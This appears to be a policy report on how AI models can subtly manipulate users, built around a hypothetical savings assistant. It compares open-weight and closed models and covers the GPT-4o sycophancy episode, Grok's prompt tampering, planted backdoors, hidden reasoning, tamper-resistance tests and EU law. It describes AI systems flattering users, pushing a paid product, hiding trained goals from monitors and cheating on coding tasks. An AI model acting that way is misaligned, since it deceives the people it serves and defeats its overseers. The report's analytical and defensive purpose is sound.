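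The existing tests also mostly aren't designed to find slants that third parties add to a model. Researchers found the slants in DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because they already knew which political topics to ask about. Nobody has a similar list of every fund, insurer or medicine that an uploader might have been paid to promote. CAISI's published evaluations covered models as their developers released them, so they wouldn't have found anything a third party added later.

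The people most likely to know about a case often have reasons to keep quiet. A deployer who ordered the slant won't report it. A company that discovers it has been giving customers slanted advice may prefer to replace the model without telling them. Many victims may not know they were affected. ProjectDiscovery's researchers warned companies that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like theirs.

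Still, d isn't zero, because thousands of people experiment with the most popular models, and small teams found the political slants. If a widely used copy pushed one product on everybody, someone would probably have noticed and reported it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore reasonable evidence against crude manipulation in popular models, but it is very weak evidence that no finance model with a few hundred downloads recommends Alder slightly too often.

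## How does the risk differ when the model is closed and reached through an API?

A closed model can have the same slant as an open-weight one, but different people can add, find and remove it. Only the provider, the company that trained the model and runs it, can change the weights directly, and it can replace a bad version for everyone within days. But outsiders can check much less, and one change can reach hundreds of millions of people.

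Much of the evidence comes from faults that companies admitted to in deployed chatbots. These cases show how closed products go wrong and how quickly their makers fix them. They are only indirect evidence about subtle manipulation, because the faults were conspicuous and nobody has shown that any of them involved a hidden goal trained into a reasoning model.

| Question | Open-weight model | Closed model reached through an API |
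|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model? | Anyone with the file and enough computing power | The provider, and customers only through tools it offers |
| Who can see the full trace? | Whoever runs the model | The provider; customers often get a summary or nothing |
| Who can examine the weights? | Anyone | The provider and people it chooses |
| Who logs use? | Whoever runs the model, if they want to | The provider, and usually the deployer too |
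| Who can withdraw a bad version? | Nobody, once other people have copies | The provider, for all users at once |
| How many people does one change reach? | Users of that copy and of any copies made from it | Potentially everyone who uses the service |

### Who controls a closed model, and who can check it

Anyone running an open-weight reasoning model can read its full trace. Providers of closed models often return only a summary, as in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests of Claude. They have commercial reasons to withhold the full trace, since a rival could use it to train a competing model (distillation).

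An accurate summary of a model's reasoning can leave out signs of manipulation. If the savings assistant's trace includes a plan to start with the Alder Fund's returns and keep the part about fees short, the summary might mention only that the model compared returns and fees.

How much a hidden trace matters depends on where the slant came from. Full traces are best at exposing an aim in the model's instructions, but a deployer who wrote those instructions already knows about it. Hiding the trace therefore does the most harm when the provider has added instructions that the deployer can't see. If the slant comes from training, even the full trace may look normal, as it did in the experiment with a hidden rule for loans.

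The provider can still monitor the model's reasoning traces, as OpenAI did when it caught a model cheating on programming tasks, but this does little to reassure someone who doubts the provider. Users also have to rely on the provider to inspect the weights. In Anthropic's auditing contest, the only team that didn't find the model's secret objective was the one that could only send it messages.

A provider that runs its own model can catch customers who misuse it. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons and banned their accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If a savings company told a closed model to push Alder and hide the commission, that instruction would pass through the provider's computers every time a saver asked a question. It is less clear that the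 provider would act on it, because many honest companies also tell chatbots to recommend their own products, and the provider would need a way to distinguish the dishonest prompts.

The provider can also switch a model off for everyone. According to the newsletter siliconsandstudio, in June 2026 an American export-control order took two leading commercial models offline worldwide for 18 days because nobody could check users' nationalities fast enough to comply. The order was unrelated to manipulation, but it shows that a provider can withdraw a model centrally and that doing so also cuts off harmless users.

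One drawback of provider-controlled updates is that customers can't always refuse them, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the company running it decides to change it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a provider's update can alter a model's tone or performance and force a business to repeat its tests. A savings company that had checked its assistant for a preference for Alder would have to check again after each update, but it might not know when an update had happened.

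### What a deployer can do without open weights

A deployer who wants to manipulate its customers may not need an open-weight model. The easiest method is to write that aim into the system prompt, which was enough in the bookshop experiment with both closed and open models.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on its own computers, and the customer gets access to that version without receiving the weights. The provider can therefore screen the examples before training, test the new version before releasing it, monitor how the customer uses it, and delete it later.

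Those checks work better against some changes than others. A filter can look for instructions on making weapons, and a test can show whether the new version has stopped refusing dangerous requests. But it isn't obvious why either would reject several thousand polite, mostly accurate conversations about pensions that slightly favor Alder. To notice the pattern, the provider would have to count how often each fund is recommended, and even then it might conclude that the customer sells Alder and says so on its website.

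A deployer can also interfere after the model has answered, by requesting several replies and showing the customer the one its own software selects. In the political experiments, selecting replies for persuasiveness added little to the persuasiveness of closed models, but a deployer who only wanted more recommendations of Alder could choose replies that recommended it. The provider would see that the deployer had requested many replies, but might not know which ones customers saw.

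Outsiders with no contract can try to influence what a model recommends by writing web pages that chatbots will pick up, a practice called generative engine optimisation. The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* quotes the head of GetMint, a French company that does this, who says it has identified 90 rules for making content that AI values. GetMint claims about 100 clients, including the fashion brand Lacoste. If Alder's managers hired such a firm, they might get their fund into the answers of both open and closed models. This resembles ordinary search marketing, but the reader of a chatbot's answer may not see which pages influenced it.

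Open weights still give a dishonest deployer some advantages. No provider sees its prompts or can close its account, and it can train the model as heavily as it likes. A modifier who wants to deceive other companies gains much more, because it can upload a slanted model to a public library for them to build on. It couldn't do that with a closed model it had fine-tuned.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

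In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had trained the new version with several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since people tend to like replies that agree with them.

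OpenAI released the new version because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and no evaluation measured it before release. OpenAI later said that going ahead despite the testers' unease was the wrong decision.

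The correction took about five days from the start of the rollout:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** The company concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

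No one could have recalled an open-weight model this way, so the episode is good evidence that recall is valuable. But it is also an example of a provider changing a model's character for a huge number of people without telling them. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Outsiders had trouble finding the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden system prompt, and compared it with the prompt after the rollback, looking for changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI said the fault arose in training, so a leaked prompt couldn't have shown it. With an open-weight model, outsiders could have compared the weights of the two versions and run them side by side.

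The update probably wasn't subtle manipulation in the strict sense, since nobody has shown that OpenAI was hiding a goal from users. Its flattery was also too obvious to last. A milder version might have passed the same tests, pleased the same users and stayed in place for months.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

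An employee had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies (Newsday, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee had bypassed xAI's process for reviewing prompt changes.

The behaviour lasted a few hours. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing an explanation late the next day that didn't say who had made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an earlier unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

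The Grok incident is the closest known case to deliberate manipulation of a closed chatbot, because an employee secretly told the model what to say about politics. The employee did this with a few lines of text, without retraining the model. People noticed because Grok brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball. If the employee had told it to lean slightly one way only when someone asked about South Africa, each answer might have looked like an ordinary opinion.

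xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on every change, to tighten its reviews, and to have staff watch for problems around the clock. Publishing prompts is useful, but outsiders can't confirm that the published text is what the company is running, or that nothing else is influencing the model.

Grok failed again that July, this time because a software update on the evening of 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, including one to follow the tone and context of the posts it was answering. The bot produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, which an outside researcher couldn't have done without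 a copy of the whole system.

### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbot providers began to depend more on advertising in 2026, which gives them a commercial reason to influence what users choose. In January, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in the free version of ChatGPT and its low-cost Go tier. Ciriello and Backholer (2026) report in *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* that the company promised to keep ads clearly separate from the chatbot's answers, prevent ads from influencing them, and avoid showing ads to users under 18 or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

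Microsoft has had ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, and Google has tested them in its AI search features. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus lets brands sponsor its replies, according to Mint's *Why your AI assistant is suddenly selling to you*. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots with a Super Bowl commercial in which a chatbot slipped an advert for a dating site into its advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercial "clearly dishonest".

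Estimates of how common the ads are differ widely. Similarweb, a data company cited by Mint, estimated that ChatGPT showed ads in about 1% of conversations. In August, *26% ответов ChatGPT содержат рекламу* (2026), from the Russian trade site Sostav.ru, put the share of answers with ads at 26%. Advertising may have grown quickly, or Sostav.ru's figure may cover only questions that suit an advert, while Similarweb's covers all conversations.

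The timing of the ads is more relevant to manipulation. According to Similarweb figures reported in Mint, Google's AI Mode places 98.5% of its ads right after the opening question, as an ordinary search engine would. Nearly a third of ChatGPT's ads come after the tenth turn of a conversation, when the user has revealed much more about what she wants.

Advertising in a chatbot becomes subtle manipulation if payment secretly affects the answers. A labelled ad next to an independent answer isn't subtle manipulation, because the user can see that someone paid for it. There is no evidence here that OpenAI lets payment affect its answers. But the company reportedly expects $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and wants $100 billion by 2030, and that goal could make its promises harder to keep. Diaz Ruiz and Turner (2026), in *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots*, warn that sponsored conversations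 could affect users' trust and the spread of misinformation.

Outsiders can partly test the promise by asking the same questions through accounts with and without ads and counting how often each gets a recommendation for an advertiser's product. As with a modified copy, detecting a small difference would take thousands of varied questions. A difference could also have an innocent cause, because free and paying users may get different models. A better test would compare how often a brand is recommended in the weeks before and after it begins to advertise, with a brand that never advertised as a control.

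Independent researchers have already begun studying the ads themselves. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them on the free and low-cost tiers. It is harder to find out whether the ads affect the answers, because researchers have to estimate what the chatbot would have said without them.

### An open model on someone else's servers

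The savings company can use an open-weight model without handling the file by paying a host to run it and sending questions through an API, as it would with a closed model. The host has most of the powers of a closed model's provider. It can read the full traces, log the conversations, withdraw the model from its service, add text to the prompt, or serve a different model from the one it advertises.

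A host would most likely substitute a different copy of the model to save money. A compressed copy needs less memory and can cost less to run, so a host may serve one without making this clear. A customer would have difficulty noticing either that or a copy that favoured Alder.

Here the published weights help, because the company can run the original itself, or pay a second host to run it, and compare the answers. Identical settings don't guarantee identical text, since small rounding differences between chips can change a word and then everything after it. The tester therefore has to compare many replies to the same questions. One way is to calculate

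D = S(host, host) + S(original, original) − 2 × S(host, original)

S is the average similarity between pairs of replies to the same question, such as the share of words they have in common. S(host, host) compares the host's replies with each other, S(original, original) does the same for the reference copy, and S(host, original) compares the host's replies with the reference copy's. If the host and the reference copy are the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

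Suppose the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55. Then D = 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. To find out whether that could be chance, the tester randomly shuffles the "host" and "original" labels among the replies and recalculates D. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test can show that something differs but not what, because compression, a different setting, an added instruction or a planted preference could each raise D. The test can also miss a narrow change, so the company should use questions like those its customers ask. If the company sends these questions through its ordinary account, mixed with real traffic, the host will have difficulty treating them differently.

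Nobody outside the provider can check a closed model for modifications by comparing it with an independent original, because there isn't one. A customer who asks the same set of questions each month may notice that the model has changed, but this can't reveal a slant that was there from the beginning.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

After reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, technology companies argued against such limits in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic replied three days later (PPC Land, 2026) and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

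The letter makes three arguments that bear on safety:

- **Inspection:** Many researchers and developers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
- **Defence:** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- **Access:** Wide availability encourages competition, and relying on a few closed models would create a few single points of failure.

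The signatories concede that open weights carry real risks, but argue that a ban is the wrong response.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that they expand access and give customers more control. He is concerned that open weights may carry more risk once a model is capable enough to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

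He disputes two of the letter's claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while developing a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says testing should settle whether openness adds risk.

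Both sides have money at stake. The State of AI observes that Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, as do Google and OpenAI, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed anyway. Signing didn't commit them to much. Neither joined the alliance for sharing open security tools that Nvidia announced three days later, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

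Neither the letter nor the reply discusses manipulation of users, and several of their arguments apply differently to it. For example, Amodei's point about guardrails is weaker, because guardrails mostly stop a model from helping a user who has bad intentions, while the saver who gets slanted advice is the victim and has asked for nothing harmful. Monitoring deployers' prompts could help her, but only if the provider knew what to look for and wanted to find it.

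The argument about defence is also less relevant. A hospital under cyberattack knows it has a problem and can use a capable model to respond, whereas a saver doesn't know that anyone is influencing her. She could ask another model for a second opinion, which might well expose Alder's high fee, but a closed model could give that opinion as well as an open one.

Open weights let more people alter a model, including people with bad intentions. But they also allow more independent models, which gives testers more to compare and limits how many people depend on any single model. If nearly everyone used the same closed model and it favoured Alder, people would come to see its advice as common sense.

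### When inspection and recall conflict

The arguments about inspection and recall are both strongest for subtle manipulation. A slight slant is hard to find in a closed model because outsiders can't examine the weights or compare them with an original. But it is easier to remove from a closed model than from an open one that thousands of people have copied.

A rough calculation shows what each is worth. If n people a day ask a model for advice, a slant changes the choice of a share s of them, someone finds it after t₁ days and removing it takes another t₂ days, then

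people affected = n × s × (t₁ + t₂)

Suppose a million people a day ask a closed chatbot about funds, and a slant in its answers changes which fund 4% of them choose, or 40,000 people a day. If the provider acts as quickly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, finding the problem in three days and finishing the repair two days later, the slant affects 200,000 people. If nobody notices for a year, it affects more than 14 million, and the provider's ability to replace the model in a day or two makes almost no difference.

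Suppose a slanted open-weight copy powers a savings app with 1,000 users a day. It affects 40 people a day, or 14,600 in a year. If the company finds out, it can switch models in an afternoon, but t₂ has no limit for other companies that downloaded the same copy and never hear about the problem. Obscure copies may also go unexamined, because the letter's community of researchers is more likely to study the latest release from DeepSeek than a finance model with a few hundred downloads.

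Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that people overrate recall. He says the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so it applies only to a laboratory's own customers, and the people Amodei worries about were never customers. This is a good objection when the danger is a terrorist with a downloaded model, but it is less convincing for manipulation through a closed chatbot, where the potential victims are the provider's own users and recall would protect them all.

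Recalling a model also depends on the provider's honesty. OpenAI wanted to fix GPT-4o because the model's flattery embarrassed the company, and xAI wanted to stop Grok's replies about South Africa. A provider that profited from a model's subtle bias toward an advertiser would have less reason to look for it.

The joint paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA takes a middle position, stating in a passage quoted by Help Net Security that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Risk also depends on the model, how people use it and what safeguards surround it. A provider usually supplies guardrails and monitoring with a closed model, whereas a company that downloads the weights has to supply its own. Both companies signed the letter, but Amodei's view that testing should decide the question is compatible with the paper's position. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international,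 was blunter, telling Cybernews that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

Microsoft and NVIDIA are closer to the truth about subtle manipulation, because which kind of model is riskier depends on who wants the slant. If the savings company itself takes money from Alder, it can manipulate its customers with either kind, and open weights mainly let it avoid the provider's scrutiny. If an uploader wants to deceive the savings company, open weights are clearly riskier, because they let a stranger supply the altered model. If the developer wants the slant, a closed model is riskier in most respects. The developer of an open-weight model can also plant a slant before release, but outsiders can then test a fixed file for years, and the developer can't quietly replace it when they start asking questions.

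## Which safeguards and laws apply?

Existing laws against deception cover a company that knowingly gives savers slanted advice. A company that an uploader has deceived depends mostly on its own checks. The safeguards developers build into open-weight models help little in either case, because they are meant to stop a model from assisting with harms such as weapons and cyberattacks. The technical evidence therefore covers whether altered models refuse harmful requests, and is only indirect evidence of whether they manipulate people. The legal analysis applies existing rules to the invented savings app, and a court might interpret those rules differently.

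| Measure | Does it reach a dishonest deployer? | Does it reach a deceived deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Training that resists later changes | No | No |
| Filtering of training data | No | No |
| Tests before release and company frameworks | No, except where a provider monitors its own closed model | No |
| Repository rules and labels | No, it can use a private copy | Partly, if someone checks the labels |
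| Output checks and logs | No, it controls them | Yes, if they cover the right things |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes, if the harm is significant | It may be liable, but gets no help finding the slant |
| EU duties for model providers | No, if the fine-tune is small | No |
| US law on deceptive practices | Yes | It may be liable, but gets no help finding the slant |
| China's rules on algorithms | Yes, for services in mainland China | Yes, through a duty to review its algorithms |

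### Training that is meant to survive changes

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and further training can undo this. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the refusals last. In one common approach, the developer simulates modifications during training and looks for weights that stay safe after them. In simplified form, the developer tries to make this quantity small:

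max H(a(θ)) + λ × E(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, a(θ) is the weights after a simulated modification a, and H is how harmful the resulting model is. The maximum is over all the modifications the developer simulates. E is the unmodified model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much that error counts.

The weak point is the list of simulated modifications, because someone can modify the model in a way that isn't on it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that each method trains against only a narrow class of changes. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. But when other teams test these defences, the best last for several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

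Reports in August 2026 that researchers could alter every open-weight model they tested come from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights, including five models with extra defences. For each combination, they looked for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. A few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

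One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12. Few companies would choose it, though, because the defended model got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

Hossain and colleagues measured refusals, and someone who wants a model to favour the Alder Fund has no reason to remove those. Even a defence that preserved refusals perfectly would not prevent the slant. To prevent it, the developer would need a version of H that scored unfair favouritism, without knowing what someone might later want to promote. A model that resisted every change to its recommendations would also resist honest fine-tuning for finance, and the ability to do such fine-tuning is one of the reasons companies choose open weights.

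Modifiers could also remove good behaviour from the original model. In its revised Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to be transparent and to help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully do this. If it released an open-weight model that did, a modifier could train the behaviour away.

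### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A modifier then has to supply the knowledge rather than unlock it. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested this on knowledge related to bioweapons. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

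Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering training data one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models whose safeguards were added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But OpenAI researchers found that one way of filtering the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper's team also points out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the protection depends on how hard the missing material is to find.

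Filtering training data seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. Casper's team found little lasting benefit from filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. Dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that seldom appear in ordinary text, whereas persuasion appears in reviews, essays, letters, court rulings and most explanations. Models persuade mainly by supplying information, so filtering out that skill would also remove much of what makes them useful.

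A savings assistant also doesn't need to have learned about Alder in training, because the deployer gives it the fund documents. Even in biology, the filtered model could answer dangerous questions when researchers gave it a textbook or paper.

Filtering training data could reduce slants that come from it, such as those from state media, but it can't prevent a slant that someone adds after release. The better-behaved models in *Alignment Pretraining* were no more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad advice.

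### Tests before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, and trained another on hacking challenges. Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI calls "High" risk. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

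This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model because it measures what other people could turn the model into. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

These tests didn't cover persuasion. In an equivalent test, testers would retrain a copy of the model to favour an invented product, then run the kind of opinion experiment described earlier. The developer could use the result to decide how strongly to warn deployers, but the test couldn't protect deployers from a particular altered copy made after it was run.

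### How company frameworks treat manipulation

The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they check for. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility to deal with it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model came close to the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting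 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does list harmful manipulation as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to meet EU and Californian rules. The company sets three levels of risk for each of the others but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand.

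That is a reasonable plan for ChatGPT, where an influence campaign might leave a pattern across many accounts. OpenAI has since expanded this oversight to monitor its most advanced models in most settings, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it can't monitor other people's copies of gpt-oss, so when it publishes the weights, it gives up its main safeguard against manipulation.

The harm from the savings assistant would probably be too small to count as severe anyway. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the earlier example, Alder's higher fee cost a saver about $11,100 over 30 years. About 90,000 savers would have to lose that much for the total to reach $1 billion. If the slant changed the choice of 4 users in 100, the app would need more than 2 million users, and the losses would build up over decades.

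Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives manipulation more prominence, making it one of three areas of misuse, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google is concerned about models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its danger level for manipulation exploratory, but tests for manipulation on people. The researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to AI steering (explicit or not) or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. The framework lets Google relax its security requirements for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

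Tse's framework is the best adapted to open weights. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Under the framework, developers should suspend a release if the model crosses the "red line" of large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. They should assess what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights, as well as how the released version behaves. They should also disclose whether they monitor a model's full reasoning or only its final answer.

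The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI helped write rules for its own products. The company did release GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and later to everyone. But Tse's team, like OpenAI and Google, is looking for unusually dangerous models, and the savings assistant needs only ordinary persuasive ability and a hidden preference to manipulate users.

### What repositories and deployers can do

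Public model libraries could refuse altered copies or require uploaders to describe them. Tech Against Terrorism wants these libraries to ban models without safeguards, but such a ban would not cover a finance model that had been altered to give slanted answers and still had its safeguards. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that his company moderates its site and removes models that break its rules, but that some of the group's proposals are incompatible with open research.

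A label would be more useful to the savings company. It could name the original model, describe the new training data and disclose who paid for the work. A repository could check the original model, because researchers have developed ways to infer it from the weights, but couldn't easily check who paid. Uploaders also don't reliably pass on information. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that limits on a model's use often disappear when people upload altered versions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the usual documentation isn't enough, and that better documentation would still need technical detection and enforcement.

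Casper and colleagues describe early research on cryptographic proofs of training, which could let an uploader prove how a model was trained without publishing the data. If this became practical for large models, a company could require such proofs. None of these rules would affect a dishonest deployer, because it can alter a model privately.

Once the assistant is running, the company can check its answers. Many deployers already use a guard model, a second model that screens requests and replies for dangerous content, but a standard one isn't designed to catch a polite recommendation of Alder. The company could instead give the same fund documents to a model from an unrelated developer and review the cases where the two models' recommendations differ. It could also have ordinary software show every fund's fee and estimated cost over 30 years beside the advice, so the assistant couldn't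 leave them out. Some customers would still follow the assistant's advice, as many shoppers in the bookshop experiment did despite the "Sponsored" labels.

Logs let the company count recommendations across thousands of real customers and, if it finds a slant, identify whom to contact. But the logs contain people's ages, incomes and plans, so keeping them creates a privacy risk.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

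Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers selling, supplying and using them, and four conditions have to hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
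3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A savings company that takes money from Alder and trains its assistant to play down fees has a fair chance of meeting the first two. The third is harder to prove for any one customer, who might have bought Alder anyway. But the Act also refers to groups of people, so a regulator could compare customers who got slanted advice with those who got neutral advice. Whether losing $11,100 over 30 years is significant harm is debatable. It would be a large loss for most savers, but a slant that cost each of them $50 would probably be legal under this article.

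The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's introduction says that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself if it complies with other laws.

A deceived company might also break the ban, because the ban can apply based on a system's effect alone, and the introduction says that nobody has to intend the harm. But the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative, and it is unclear whether an uploader's purpose would count against a company that didn't know about it. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to test its model but doesn't help it run the tests.

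The ban may be harder to apply to the uploader than to either kind of deployer. It covers AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A person who uploads slanted weights for free may therefore fall outside the ban, even if only the uploader meant to deceive anyone.

### Open-source exemptions and the compute threshold

The EU AI Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Article 5. An open licence therefore does not exempt a savings app that gives slanted advice from that article.

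A separate exemption lets developers of free and open-source general-purpose models skip some technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 define open-source narrowly. A licence that requires large users to get a separate agreement, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's does, probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, so one finance app would rarely qualify. Tse and colleagues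 note that developers of such open models still have to test them and report serious incidents.

Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A small fine-tune is nowhere near that. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

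C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose someone fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. Then D is 30 million, and

C = 6 × 117 billion × 30 million ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹

This is an overestimate, because gpt-oss-120b uses only some of its weights for each token. The original training took 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the threshold is a third of that, or about 10²⁴. The fine-tune is almost 50,000 times too small to reach it, and the modifier would need nearly 500 million conversations to do so.

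If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use one of two fixed numbers. The lower one is a third of 10²³, which is still about 1,600 times what this fine-tune used. A modifier who crossed the threshold would mostly have to document their own changes.

The amount of computing power used to change a model is a very poor guide to whether the change is manipulative. The computing-power threshold still makes sense as a way to spare hobbyists paperwork, and a model's general abilities depend partly on computing power.

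### Who pays for the harm

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies that distribute open-weight models commercially should be liable for foreseeable harm. It cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Such liability could give a commercial uploader a reason to check its models. But the directive would do little for the saver, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The saver would have to rely on other rules, such as those requiring investment firms to disclose commissions and act in their clients' interests.

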